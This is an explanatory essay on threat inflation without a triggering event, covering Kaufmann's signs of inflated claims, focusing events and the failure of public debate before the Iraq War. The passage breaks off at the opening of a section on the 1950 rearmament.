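# Threat inflation without a triggering event: from the bomber gap to the AI race with China

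## What does it mean to inflate a threat without a triggering event?

Threat inflation is the exaggeration of a foreign danger beyond what the evidence supports. Much of the research on it concerns the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the government of George W. Bush justified with claims about Iraqi weapons and terrorist ties that later proved baseless or badly overstated. But the invasion came eighteen months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so it is a poor guide to what exaggeration can do without a triggering event. A better test is a campaign in which officials, politicians, experts, firms or advocacy groups put forward an account of a threat and its remedy (an "elite narrative") when no such event has occurred. Their audience then has only the account to go on.

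Possible cases in American history since 1945 include the first Committee on the Present Danger's campaign for rearmament in 1950, the bomber gap, the missile gap, the Team B exercise of 1976 and the second Committee on the Present Danger. The current candidate is the claim that the United States and China are racing to build advanced AI and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. Asking whether alarm "worked" in any of these cases combines several questions, which most of the definitions below are meant to separate.

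### Four signs of an inflated claim

Thrall and Cramer, who edited a volume on the subject, define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create more concern about a threat than disinterested analysis would justify. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, focuses on the claims rather than the effort behind them. His version is easier to apply because public claims are nearly always documented and motives rarely are. He lists four signs, any one of which is enough to count as threat inflation. An invented case illustrates each sign. A defence minister in a coastal state is worried about the submarines of a rival, Norland.

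1. Claims beyond the plausible range. Independent naval experts expect Norland to have between 20 and 40 submarines in five years' time. The minister tells parliament to expect 100.
2. Worst-case claims across unrelated facts. The minister also takes the gloomiest available view of the range of Norland's torpedoes, the size of its grain harvest, the health of its moderate prime minister and the loyalty of a neutral neighbour.
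3. Double standards for evidence. A defector describes a hidden shipyard, and the ministry publishes his story within a week. Another defector, with the same access, says that the yard is derelict, and the ministry asks him for photographs.
4. Circular logic. The minister infers the hidden submarines from Norland's hostile intentions, and the hostile intentions from the hidden submarines.

The worst-case pattern is suspicious because several unrelated gloomy views are unlikely to all be right. If each of the minister's four views has a one-in-five chance of being right, and the four matters are unrelated, the chance that all of them are right is one in 625. An analyst with no stake in the answer would expect some bad news and some good. The inference fails if the facts share a cause. For example, a Norland preparing for war might well hoard grain and court the neutral. Kaufmann therefore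 restricts this sign to facts with little or no logical connection.

A claim defended with double standards or circular logic can still be true. These faults in reasoning show only that the speaker's confidence did not come from the evidence.

The plausible range is harder to pin down, because someone has to decide which experts are disinterested. A Cato Institute chapter on American defence politics points out that most information on military secrets comes from the government or from analysts with ties to it. For American cases, a useful reference is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the formal joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, which records dissents and so shows how far informed people disagreed at the time. Kaufmann uses an Estimate in roughly this way. In 2002 officials were describing Saddam Hussein as a madman whom nothing could deter, while the agencies judged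 in an Estimate that October that he was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction. However, the agencies that write Estimates have budgets and reputations at stake, and they can all be wrong together.

### Error, caution and hindsight

A claim can be false without being inflated. If the minister's staff weigh every report by the same standard and conclude that Norland will have 40 submarines, and Norland then builds 15, they have made an honest error. A minister who claims 100 without evidence, however, is inflating the threat even if Norland goes on to build 100.

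Caution also differs from threat inflation. A careful planner may think there is only a one-in-ten chance that Norland has a fleet of 60 submarines and still recommend preparing for it. If being caught short would cost twenty times as much as the extra ships, the expected loss is twice the price of the ships, so preparation is the better bet. Kaufmann contrasts threat inflation with "ordinary conservatism", by which he presumably means something like this. The planner's recommendation is conservative, but her description of Norland is accurate because it includes the one-in-ten chance. She would inflate the threat if she left out the probability and mentioned only the 60 submarines. The Cato Institute gives the example of someone who warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches and illustrates the danger with burials in the Canadian Rockies. Such a warning can inflate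 the danger even if every word is true. The Institute concedes that prudent warning and inflation can be difficult to separate, especially when it is the speaker's job to warn.

Scholars disagree about how much threat inflation is deliberate. The Cato Institute argues that leaders who purposely mislead the public are the main cause. It says academic work leans too heavily on misperception (psychological bias, ignorance, intelligence mistakes), partly because that diagnosis gives academics a useful role in correcting the errors. The dispute matters more for deciding who is to blame and which remedies might help than for judging whether exaggeration wins support, since a sincere alarmist may persuade people at least as well as a cynical one.

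These distinctions are harder to draw once the outcome is known. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) describes experiments in which psychologists gave people a 150-word account of the 1814 struggle between the British and the Gurkhas and asked them to judge the likelihood of four possible outcomes. People who did not know the result put a British victory at 33.8 per cent, while those who read an extra sentence announcing a British victory put it at 57.2 per cent. People told that the Gurkhas had won put a Gurkha victory at 38.4 per cent, against 21.3 per cent among those not told the result. Across six such experiments with 547 subjects, believing that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled its apparent likelihood. Telling people to answer as if they did not know the result made little difference.

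So a historian who knows that the feared fleet never sailed will tend to find the original warning sillier than it was, and, as the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* notes, will tend to overrate how well he would have judged the matter himself. The warners' memories are no more reliable. In an experiment on President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, people remembered having given lower odds than they really had to events that then failed to happen, although the distortion was weaker than for events that did happen. A retired official who recalls that he never quite believed the worst may be perfectly sincere and still wrong, and what he wrote at the time is better evidence. (The subjects in these experiments were students. The Center's author tried a small version with real analysts and got results that were not clear-cut but leaned the same way.)

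The Center suggests a partial remedy: asking whether the opposite outcome would have looked predictable from the information available at the time. If Norland had built its 60 submarines, would the reports the minister had have seemed like ample warning? If so, the claim was probably within the plausible range, however foolish it looks now.

### What counts as a triggering event

A triggering event is a sudden, widely noticed event, such as an attack, an invasion or a rival's technical feat, that makes a danger vivid to the public. Scholars of domestic policy use a similar concept, the focusing event. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, in a book on how issues reach the American government's agenda. He used it loosely to cover a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and even a policy maker's personal experience (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During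 Disaster*, 2021). Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in 1997. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, concentrates that harm on a particular area or community, and becomes known to policy makers and the public at virtually the same time.

A later conference paper, Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), proposes dropping symbols and personal experiences from the definition of a focusing event, because neither has a definite time and place. Anyone studying threat inflation needs this narrower definition. If a catchphrase could count as an event, every successful campaign would produce its own event, and nobody could show that talk alone had been enough to inflate a threat. Birkland also excludes things that the main players can plan in advance, such as a protest rally. By that standard,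 an alarming speech or a well-timed leak is part of the campaign rather than a triggering event.

It can still be unclear whether a triggering event has occurred. A rival's technical feat may follow years of visible work, so specialists see it as part of a trend while the public sees a sudden event. DeLeo and colleagues find no sharp distinction between events and indicators, the statistics that track a problem. When bad figures accumulate fast enough, as case counts did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, they can put a problem on the agenda much as a disaster does. A rapid series of frightening intelligence figures might do the same.

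Kingdon explained the importance of events in terms of timing. He described three separate streams in government: problems, proposals that specialists have been refining, and politics, which includes the national mood and election results. Major change happens when the three join during a brief opening, which he called a policy window. Proposals take years to mature, while attention shifts quickly between issues. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) quotes Kingdon's observation that advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Once a window opens, it is too late to draft a new plan, so anyone who already has one has a large advantage.

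The policy adopted after a triggering event may have little to do with that event. In *The Iraq War and Agenda Setting* (2007), Michael Mazarr applies Kingdon's scheme to the Iraq decision and finds a group of activists who had argued for years for removing Saddam Hussein. He observes that the evidence about Iraqi weapons was the same on September 10, 2001 as on September 13, yet nobody in the government was talking about invasion before the attacks. Iraq had little or nothing to do with the attacks, but they gave the activists a chance to advance a cause they already had. The forum essay *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* raises the same possibility for AI, that a catastrophe might lead to extreme responses with no direct connection to what had gone wrong.

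Such openings are especially valuable in the United States because power is spread among branches of government, committees, agencies and private groups, each of which can obstruct a change of policy. According to the Cato Institute, a crisis temporarily gives them a common purpose. On this view, threat inflation is an attempt to create that unity without a crisis. The Institute concludes that alarmism rarely works and that its failure tends to lead to stronger warnings.

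Events can draw attention to a problem without changing policy. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed the dominant issues on the agenda, but an issue can reach the agenda without producing a new policy. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings draw intense attention but do not often lead to new policy. Birkland's 2019 paper concludes that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create policies by themselves, and that an observer can judge how much an event focused attention only by watching what followed. Judging events this way risks circular reasoning, in which an event is assumed to have been decisive because action came after it. Most of this research also concerns oil spills, storms and epidemics, so its lessons apply to foreign threats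 only by analogy.

Policy windows can also open without a shock. Kingdon's list of causes includes election results, changes of administration and swings in the national mood, and Cairney reports that a quantitative study of Canadian politics found elections to be the most frequent cause. A campaign that succeeds without a triggering event may therefore have succeeded because a new president already agreed with it.

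### Levels of action and audiences

"Support for action" can mean anything from a slightly larger budget to an invasion. Sorting actions into four levels, by increasing cost and risk, makes the cases easier to compare.

| Level | What it involves | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Added spending | More money for existing or planned programmes | Congress, usually with the president |
| Defeat of an agreement | Blocking a treaty or similar deal with the rival | For a treaty, just over a third of the Senate |
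| Large peacetime rearmament or economic controls | A steep rise in the military budget, or sweeping limits on trade, investment or production | President and Congress, often for years, and voters who will bear the cost |
| Preventive war | War to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, when no attack is imminent | The president above all, with Congress and the public at least willing to go along |

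Drastic action, meaning a costly break with existing policy, begins at the third level. American policy towards Iraq moved from the low end of the scale to the high end within five years. In 1998, advocates of removing Saddam Hussein obtained $97 million for Iraqi opposition groups, which Kaufmann considers the most they could get at the time. In 2003, the United States went to war to remove him.

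Success low on the scale is weak evidence of success higher up, because the policies burden different people. The Cato Institute argues that when a policy's costs are spread thinly over all taxpayers, few people have reason to study it or organise against it, while the agencies and firms that benefit have strong reason to promote it. This describes added spending well, but not conscription. Men who faced the Vietnam draft learned more about the war and were more likely to oppose it. Export controls fall somewhere in between, since the firms that lose sales have the motive and the means to object.

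The president, Congress and the public are separate audiences, and a campaign may persuade one without persuading the others. Presidential decisions show up in budgets and internal papers, congressional ones in votes, and public opinion in polls. A campaign could succeed without changing public opinion if it persuades the right officials. Mazarr's study suggests that the president matters most on questions of war. Once George W. Bush leaned towards removing Saddam Hussein, the usual disputes within the executive branch, which might have exposed weak assumptions, tended to fade.

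### Three things to establish

For each case, an investigator has to establish whether the claim was inflated, whether an event helped it gain acceptance, and what action followed that would not have happened otherwise.

Kaufmann's signs show whether a threat was inflated, as long as the investigator applies them to what experts could have known when the claim was made. A triggering event complicates this because it provides new information as well as stirring emotion. If Norland suddenly invades the neutral neighbour, disinterested experts may revise their view of Norland's intentions, and a claim they would have found implausible in May could be plausible by July.

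Whether an event helped a campaign can be judged mainly from dates. If a shock arrives halfway through, we can compare what the government had approved the day before with what it approved afterwards. Mazarr reasons this way about Iraq, where the evidence stayed the same but the policy changed after the September 11 attacks. Showing the power of elite narratives requires a case in which a claim spreads and policy changes without such an event.

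The hardest part to establish is that the action would not have happened otherwise, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the minister had kept quiet. A partly real threat would have produced some response anyway. If a sober estimate of 30 Norland submarines would have led parliament to buy 20 escort ships, and the minister's claim of 100 led it to buy 50, the exaggeration accounts for at most 30 of those ships. It accounts for fewer if a newly elected government had already promised a bigger navy.

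## Why might open debate fail to correct an exaggerated threat?

When a democratic government exaggerates a foreign danger, people who know better are free to object publicly. The political scientists Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera argued in the 1990s that this helps protect mature democracies from reckless wars. According to this theory of the marketplace of ideas, advocates of a risky policy cannot avoid a wide-ranging debate, critics examine their reasoning and evidence in public, and baseless or self-serving arguments lose support. Kaufmann notes that much of the research on why democracies rarely fight one another relies on some version of the theory. In his article on Iraq, he tries to explain why the marketplace failed in that case.

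### The voter in the middle

The theory rests on a model of voting that the economist Anthony Downs published in 1957. Suppose five voters want to spend 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 billion dollars on a new fleet, and each votes for the proposal closest to their own figure. A proposal of 20 billion beats any rival. Against 50 billion it wins the first three voters, and against 10 billion it wins the last three. Politicians who want a majority therefore have to satisfy the median voter, the one in the middle. In foreign policy, that voter pays taxes for a war and may lose a son in it, but probably doesn't profit from military spending. She has good reason to examine the case for war closely, and if debate is working properly, she should reject a bad one.

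Kaufmann points out that this model assumes a lot. The choice has to lie on a single scale, from less of something to more of it. Voters have to understand how each policy would affect them, which may require the terms of the debate to stay the same for a considerable time. The model also assumes that no speaker has much more authority than the others, since such a speaker could decide what the argument is about.

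Snyder put forward a weaker version of the theory, that democracies correct their errors quickly once experience exposes them. Kaufmann reads Downs's logic as implying the stronger claim that debate should prevent many of the errors in the first place. The months before the Iraq war are evidence about the stronger claim. Evidence about the weaker one comes from what Americans believed afterwards, and it is mixed. In polls from early 2004, after searches for weapons of mass destruction had failed, 57 per cent still believed that Iraq had possessed them before the war, and 36 per cent believed that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved in the September 11 attacks. Approval of President Bush's handling of the war fell from 71 per cent to between 41 and 46 per cent, but Kaufmann attributes this to casualties and continuing resistance.

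He concedes that a lasting loss of appetite for foreign military adventures would support the theory. Sarah Kreps, in a 2011 review of the Thrall and Cramer volume and another book, cites polls from 2009 and 2010 in which a strong majority of Americans were willing to use force to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The public doesn't seem to have been put off preventive action, although it is easier to tell a pollster that one would support a war than to support it.

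### Changing the question

Before 2002, American debate about Iraq centred on whether Hussein would attack his neighbours, and most experts thought that American military power would deter him. Condoleezza Rice, soon to be Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that any Iraqi weapons of mass destruction would be unusable, because using them would bring "national obliteration". Colin Powell, then secretary of state, said in February 2001 that he was confident Iraq could be contained. Advocates of overthrowing Hussein warned that containment would fail and destabilise the Middle East, but they made almost no impact.

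Through issue manipulation, the first of Kaufmann's five factors, the losing side of a debate can win by making a second question decisive, without changing anyone's view on the first. The table shows a hypothetical electorate of 100 voters. Sixty prefer to contain Iraq and 40 prefer regime change, so containment wins. The minority then persuades everyone that another question matters more, namely whether the United States should act to prevent a direct Iraqi attack on America.

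| Illustrative electorate | Favour action against a direct threat | Oppose action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer containment | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Prefer regime change | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

Action now wins by 63 votes to 37. The 25 voters who crossed over have not changed their minds about the old question, and a new vote on it would still go 60 to 40 for containment. The minority kept 38 of its own supporters, so it needed only 13 of the other 60 to reach a majority of 51.

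The second question must keep the minority together (it loses only two voters here) while splitting the majority so badly that its leaders have no good response. If the leaders of the containment camp support action, they abandon 35 of their 60 supporters, and if they oppose it, they lose the other 25 and the vote. The tactic can work even on voters who recognize it, because anyone who accepts that an attack on America would be worse than anything Iraq might do to Kuwait has little choice but to base their vote on the possible attack.

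Kaufmann traces the idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow and the political scientist William Riker. Arrow showed that when people choose among three or more policies and more than one value is at stake, no system of majority rule can reliably combine their preferences into a "will of the majority". Suppose one third of voters ranks containment first, air strikes second and invasion last. A second third ranks air strikes first, invasion second and containment last. The last third wants the job done properly or not at all, so it ranks invasion first, containment second and air strikes last. Two-thirds of voters then prefer containment to air strikes, two-thirds prefer air strikes to invasion, and two-thirds prefer invasion to containment. Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any result. The preferences in the table don't form such a loop, so the connection with Arrow is weaker than Kaufmann's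 name for the tactic ("Arrovian") suggests. In both examples, though, the majority depends on who frames the choice.

Riker's classic example is the politics of slavery. By Kaufmann's count, the party of commerce and industry, under its various names, won only two of the fifteen presidential elections from 1800 to 1856, because most voters sided with the agrarian Democrats. The Republicans won power after slavery replaced economic policy as the main national issue and split the northern Democrats from the southern ones. They then dominated national politics for most of seventy years and enacted a commercial programme that may never have had majority support. Kaufmann adds that churches and abolitionists did at least as much as the party to raise the issue of slavery.

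Kaufmann claims that Bush and his officials did something very similar with Iraq. They stopped arguing over whether Hussein could threaten the region and began to describe him as a madman who would attack Americans at any risk to himself, so it was no longer enough to reply that containment was working. This was easier than it would have been on a domestic issue such as abortion, because most Americans had no fixed views on Iraq. It was also unpleasant for any politician to argue in public that a foreign dictator was less hostile than the president said. There was so little debate on the point that Kaufmann could find no poll asking whether Hussein could be deterred.

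The model fits this case imperfectly, however. The Republicans of the 1850s did not have to convince anyone that slavery existed, but the Bush administration needed people to accept new beliefs about the facts as well as a new question, and they did. In late 2002, between 70 and 90 per cent of Americans told pollsters that Hussein would sooner or later attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction. Issue manipulation explains why those beliefs were so useful once people held them, but not why people came to hold them on such poor evidence.

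Open debate can fail partly because experts outside the government also exaggerate the threat. In 2002 the analyst Kenneth Pollack published a book arguing that Hussein was unusually reckless, and it won over moderates and liberals who would not have trusted Bush. At least ten members of Congress cited Pollack when explaining their support for war. In 1999 he had co-written an article saying that there was no better alternative to containment. His book relied mainly on seven decisions that Hussein made, or allegedly made, between 1974 and 1993. Kaufmann examines all seven and finds that none strongly supports the charge of recklessness. Pollack treats the 1980 invasion of Iran as a colossal miscalculation, but most of the major powers had also misjudged Iran's strength. Pollack also argues that nobody could have deterred the 1990 invasion of Kuwait, but American officials had hardly tried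 to deter it. They had been saying that the United States had no obligation to defend Kuwait. The marketplace of ideas is supposed to supply this kind of scrutiny, but Kaufmann's critique takes five dense pages of history and appeared in the summer of 2004, more than a year after the invasion of Iraq.

### Secrets and authority

The second factor is control of intelligence, because critics can test only the evidence they can see. Shortly before Congress voted on the use of force in October 2002, the administration released part of a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraqi weapons but kept secret 40 caveats and official dissents. In one of them, the State Department's intelligence bureau declined to assume that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The bureau also judged that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy, a main piece of evidence in the public case, were not meant for nuclear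 use. The government did not declassify the dissents until July 2003, four months after the invasion.

Officials were also selective with individual witnesses. General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in 1995 and told UN interrogators that Iraq had lied to inspectors about its earlier work. The administration used that part of his testimony but did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the 1991 war. It also paid for intelligence from defectors supplied by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that stood to gain from Saddam Hussein's fall. Analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency repeatedly warned that such sources were unreliable, so Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld set up a separate office willing to vouch for them.

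Kaufmann thinks control of intelligence was probably a necessary condition for the Iraq War. But he also says the information needed to debunk nearly all the administration's claims was available outside the government as well as inside it. These statements are in some tension, because secrecy can't be the whole explanation if critics could already refute the claims. The dates help a little to reconcile them. When Congress voted in October 2002, UN inspectors had been absent from Iraq for almost four years and outsiders had little to go on. By March 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had spent over three months visiting suspect sites, and the agency's head had publicly reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Secrecy therefore probably mattered a good deal to the congressional vote and much less to the public's willingness to go to war five months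 later.

By March the inspectors and the White House were in open conflict, and most people sided with the White House. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that the head of the IAEA was wrong and that his agency had consistently underestimated Iraq. According to Kaufmann, the agency's record on Iraq was better than that of its more alarmist critics. But in a poll the previous December, Americans had said by 52 per cent to 36 that they would trust the administration over international inspectors. Public confidence that Iraq had a nuclear programme fell only marginally during the inspections.

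The third factor, presidential authority, can keep open debate from correcting an exaggerated threat. In domestic policy the president competes with institutions such as Congress, the courts, unions and churches, and no one can easily dictate what the argument is about. In national security nobody of similar standing can contest the framing, so critics end up answering the president's claims one at a time. Authority also makes careful wording more effective. In his 2003 State of the Union address, Bush asked Americans to imagine the September 11 hijackers "this time armed by Saddam Hussein". He didn't say that Hussein had helped them, but in various polls between 45 and 66 per cent of the public believed that he had. In the same speech, Bush attributed a story about Iraq seeking uranium in Niger to British intelligence, although the CIA had already told both the White House and the British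 that the story was not credible.

Kreps reports that two other scholars, Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz, argue that Kaufmann exaggerates the power of the presidential platform and underplays the media's independent role. Their objection is fair, since a president's words reach most people through journalists who could have covered them differently.

### The opposition, the press and the experts

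The fourth factor is the weakness of countervailing institutions (the opposition party, the press and independent experts), which are supposed to check what the government says. The Democrats were in roughly the position of the 60 voters in the table. Many of their leaders had accepted that the possibility of a direct attack outweighed everything else, and those who disagreed could not persuade the rest. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002. According to Kaufmann, none of them questioned the administration's claims about Hussein's intentions or the nuclear threat. In October, 77 senators and 296 representatives voted to authorise force, and many gave the nuclear danger as a main reason. This is weak evidence that they believed in the danger, because a member who voted out of fear of looking soft would presumably have given the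 same reason. Kaufmann says only that the political class was "either persuaded or intimidated".

Reporters tend to build controversy around prominent opponents, and they had less to report without them. The media-monitoring group FAIR examined the nightly news on ABC, NBC, CBS and PBS over two weeks in January and February 2003 and counted 393 people quoted in stories on Iraq. More than half were American officials. Sceptics made up 17 per cent, most of them officials from Iraq or other foreign countries. Only 4 per cent of the sources, about 16 people, were sceptical Americans, and only about eight of those belonged to an advocacy or expert organisation.

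The study has limits. FAIR campaigns against what it sees as the media's deference to officials, and it titled its report *In Iraq Crisis, Networks Are Megaphones for Official Views*. The two weeks it studied also included Powell's presentation to the UN Security Council on February 5, when even a sceptical network would have quoted many officials. And the count shows only who spoke, not what viewers believed. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a theory in which critics get a proper hearing.

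Kaufmann gives two main reasons why independent experts had so little influence. Academics are usually divided and seldom present a united case against the government. When a critic did speak up, a conservative think tank could produce someone of apparently equal standing to contradict him, and most viewers couldn't tell which of the two was better qualified or less partisan. Even a united profession might have little influence. *Scholarly activism* (Farrell, 2007) describes an open letter against the war whose organisers, Patrick Jackson and Stuart Kaufman, judged it a "remarkable success" at building consensus among scholars of international relations but a "miserable failure" in its effect on public debate.

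Experts can also be united and mistaken. Robert Jervis, another contributor to the Thrall and Cramer volume, argues that the belief in Iraqi weapons was largely an honest error. Hussein had used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds, had tried for decades to build a nuclear bomb and had obstructed inspectors, so almost everyone read the scattered evidence the same way. If Jervis is right, debate could do little to correct the error, because it can expose a false claim only if somebody disputes it. His argument is strongest for chemical and biological weapons. Kaufmann accepts that many experts thought Iraq probably had active programmes for both, and he faults officials mainly for claiming certainty. Jervis's argument is weaker for the supposed nuclear programme and weaker still for the supposed alliance with al-Qaeda, which American intelligence officials were disputing before the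 war.

### Was September 11 necessary?

The fifth factor is the shock of the September 11 attacks. They made an attack by another enemy easier to believe in, and frightened people may have been less sceptical of anyone who promised to make them safer. The other four factors are normally present in American politics, and in other democracies with strong executives, so if they were enough alone, a president could successfully exaggerate a threat at almost any time. If the shock was also necessary, the danger is confined to the years after a disaster. Kaufmann leaves the question open. He says that September 11 was unique and that nobody can list all the other events that might have served the same purpose. The attacks helped win support for a war against a country that had not carried them out, which suggests to him that advocates have some freedom in the events they use.

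The polls show the effects of both the shock of the attacks and the administration's campaign. In November 2001, 74 per cent of Americans supported invading Iraq. Support declined steadily to about 50 per cent in August 2002, when the administration stepped up its public case, then rose to 66 per cent in March 2003. The campaign therefore won back about two-thirds of the lost support. Some of the early support was probably weak. In March 2002, 67 per cent favoured air strikes in one poll, but only 46 per cent favoured sending ground troops.

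These figures fit the view that fear fades and that officials have to keep renewing it. They don't show that the campaign created a majority for war, since half the public was in favour even when support was lowest. Kreps makes a similar point against those who trust the public to restrain its leaders, noting that Americans supported the war before the administration began to argue for it, although they generally wanted allies. Support for invading without UN approval or allied help changed much more, rising from 20 per cent in June 2002 to 45 per cent in August and 55 per cent the following March. But most of that rise came by late August, when the campaign was only beginning, so it is hard to credit the autumn's speeches with more than the last ten points.

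Polls taken after September 2001 can't show what a similar campaign would have achieved without the attacks. The best evidence for that is an earlier attempt. In January 1998, Rumsfeld, Paul Wolfowitz, Richard Perle and 15 others signed an open letter urging President Clinton to remove Hussein from power. They got only $97 million from Congress for the Iraqi National Congress. Five years later the United States invaded. Even if the same people made the same case both times, the attacks may not be the only reason the outcome differed, because much else had changed, most importantly the president.

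| | 1998 | January to August 2001 | 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Clinton | Bush | Bush |
| Leading advocates | Outside the government | Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz run the Pentagon | Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz run the Pentagon |
| Usual framing | Danger to the region | Danger to the region | Direct attack on America |
| Recent mass attack in the US | No | No | Yes |
| Outcome | $97 million for exiles | No public campaign for war | Invasion |

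In 1998 the advocates had to persuade a president who did not share their views, and they could not release intelligence selectively or use the presidency to set the terms of the debate. That October the *Washington Post* ran a headline about Congress stoking visions of war while the White House feared "fiasco in aid to rebels". By 2002 Rumsfeld was secretary of defense and Wolfowitz was his deputy. They and their colleagues could now do both, and they had a more alarming argument. The failure of 1998 shows how little a pressure group could get out of Congress without the president, but it is much weaker evidence of what a determined president could have got without a shock.

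The first eight months of 2001 are a closer comparison, because Bush was already president and several of the advocates were already in office. Kaufmann cites books by or about former insiders, which indicate that Bush and his top officials were set on regime change from early 2001. They did not begin a public campaign for war until the summer of 2002. Mazarr's study, which found nobody in the government talking about invasion before the September 11 attacks, is compatible with this if officials wanted Hussein gone but had no plan to invade. The attacks are the obvious explanation for the later move to war. Presidential authority and control of intelligence can't explain it, since Bush had both throughout. Still, eight months is a short time for a new government, and nobody can rule out that he would have invaded Iraq without the attacks.

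September 11 could have mattered by influencing the president or by influencing everyone else. The evidence from 2001 is mostly about the president, and historians and political scientists disagree about his motives. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a review of two decades of scholarship, describes the main divide as between scholars who stress security and those who stress hegemony, meaning American dominance. If security was the motive, the attacks may have changed what officials feared, whereas if it was hegemony, the attacks gave them an opportunity to do something they already wanted to do. On either view, a president who had made up his mind still had to win over Congress and the public, and Kaufmann's critics disagree with him most about this step.

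### Other explanations

Benjamin Friedman, who writes on American defence politics, doubts that the median voter will catch an exaggerated threat. When a policy costs each taxpayer little, most people sensibly remain ignorant about the threat behind it and rely on a party or a trusted official. Rival interests sometimes check the claim for them. If the army exaggerates an enemy's strength to get money for more soldiers, the air force may correct it for fear that the money will come out of its own budget. But when no group stands to lose much, the exaggeration goes uncorrected.

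This seems a sound account of why so few organised groups fought the case for war, since the United States had a volunteer army and most taxpayers expected to pay little. It can't explain the timing, because these incentives were the same in 2001 as in 2002. It should work best for threats that support large budgets year after year, and these may not need a triggering event.

Trevor Thrall questions whether facts decide such debates. As Kreps summarises him, support for the Iraq war depended on how leaders framed it as well as on the evidence. She also suggests that leaders could present almost any use of force as a defence of American values. If so, better intelligence and braver journalists would change less than Kaufmann hopes, because people who back a war as an expression of their values have little reason to abandon it when a factual claim proves false. The persistence of false beliefs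 into 2004 fits this fairly well. But Kaufmann found a few polls that asked about invading Iraq to save its people from Hussein, to promote democracy or to safeguard oil, and only small minorities were in favour. The administration apparently needed the threat as well as values to win a majority, and Wolfowitz came close to saying so in May 2003 when he explained that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the reason everyone could agree on.

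A third account, Jane Kellett Cramer's *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), blames the failure of debate before the Iraq War on pressure to be patriotic, rather than on the president's powers or public fear after September 11. In her view, a majority opposed the war in early 2002 but stayed silent, and then lost the struggle over the war resolution under this pressure. She traces the pressure to two norms that took root during the Cold War, one discouraging open debate about national security and the other encouraging deference to the president on decisions about war. Kaufmann, by contrast, treats patriotism as an ordinary human tendency that makes it awkward to defend a foreign enemy. Kreps reads Cramer as saying that Democrats in Congress voted for war to look strong.

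If Cramer is right, a campaign shouldn't need a triggering event, because the norms are always present. Her theory also predicts a difference between threats that leaders treat as matters of national security and equally serious threats that they don't. But standing norms, like standing interests, have trouble explaining timing. The norms were already in place in 1998, when the advocates got only $97 million. Her best answer is probably that people defer to presidents, not to the advocates who write to them. In that case, what changed was the choice of president, which is close to Kaufmann's own position.

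Krebs and Kaufmann set out competing explanations of the failure in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005). Krebs thinks the September 11 attacks explain far more of the administration's success than the powers of the presidency, which he thinks explain little. The attacks were recent and vivid, so people overestimated the chance of another one and began to think about what was possible instead of what was probable. Even the administration considered an Iraqi strike on the American mainland unlikely, but after September 11 the public was ready to find it plausible.

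Democratic politicians, on this account, were mostly not persuaded. They kept quiet because they had no reply that their audience would accept, a predicament that Krebs and Jackson call rhetorical coercion. Krebs goes through the replies they might have tried:

- They could have called Hussein a minor figure, but both parties had treated him as a serious threat for years.
- They could have said that he was deterrable, but the alleged link to al-Qaeda and Pollack's testimony undercut this.
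- They could have said that he was probably not building nuclear weapons, but the mere possibility now outweighed the probability.
- They could have asked to deal with al-Qaeda first, but the administration was forecasting a welcome for American troops, so the country seemed able to do both.

Only the third of these blocked replies depends directly on the shock of September 11. The bipartisan view of Hussein as a serious threat predated the attacks. The alleged link to al-Qaeda did draw its force from them, but people believed it largely because the president and his officials kept suggesting it, which is Kaufmann's point about authority. The forecast of an easy occupation also came from the administration. Krebs's list therefore gives the presidency a larger role than his conclusion does. Kaufmann had already accepted in his original article that the attacks may have made the public less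 sceptical and helped to change the question. The two disagree about whether the presidency could have convinced the public of the threat after a lesser shock, or without one.

Daniel Nexon, who quotes Krebs at length in *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), finds the central argument persuasive but has two worries about it. Krebs uses one mechanism for the public (fear) and another for politicians (a lack of usable arguments), although many Democrats may also have been afraid that Bush was right. The argument also risks circularity if it concludes that no opposition could have succeeded because the actual opposition failed. Opponents might have done better with better organisation, or with an appeal less suited to policy specialists that nobody thought of at the time. Kaufmann's argument has a similar problem, since he infers the strength of presidential authority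 partly from the president's success. Iraq can't settle the dispute, because Bush never tried to sell the war to a public that had not recently been attacked. Kaufmann proposes comparing Iraq with earlier American cases, democracies with weaker executives, and countries that are not democracies.

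## Did the case for rearmament in 1950 succeed before the Korean War?

Kaufmann's proposal to compare Iraq with earlier American cases can start with the rearmament of 1950, when the United States more than tripled its annual military appropriations within a year. Officials had finished writing the case for a large build-up by April 7, 1950, eleven weeks before North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25. Comparing policy before and after the invasion gives a rough test of how much the argument could achieve on its own. Harry Truman was president throughout, so this comparison avoids the biggest difficulty in comparing Iraq policy in 1998 with policy in 2003, which is the change of president.

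### A warning without a price

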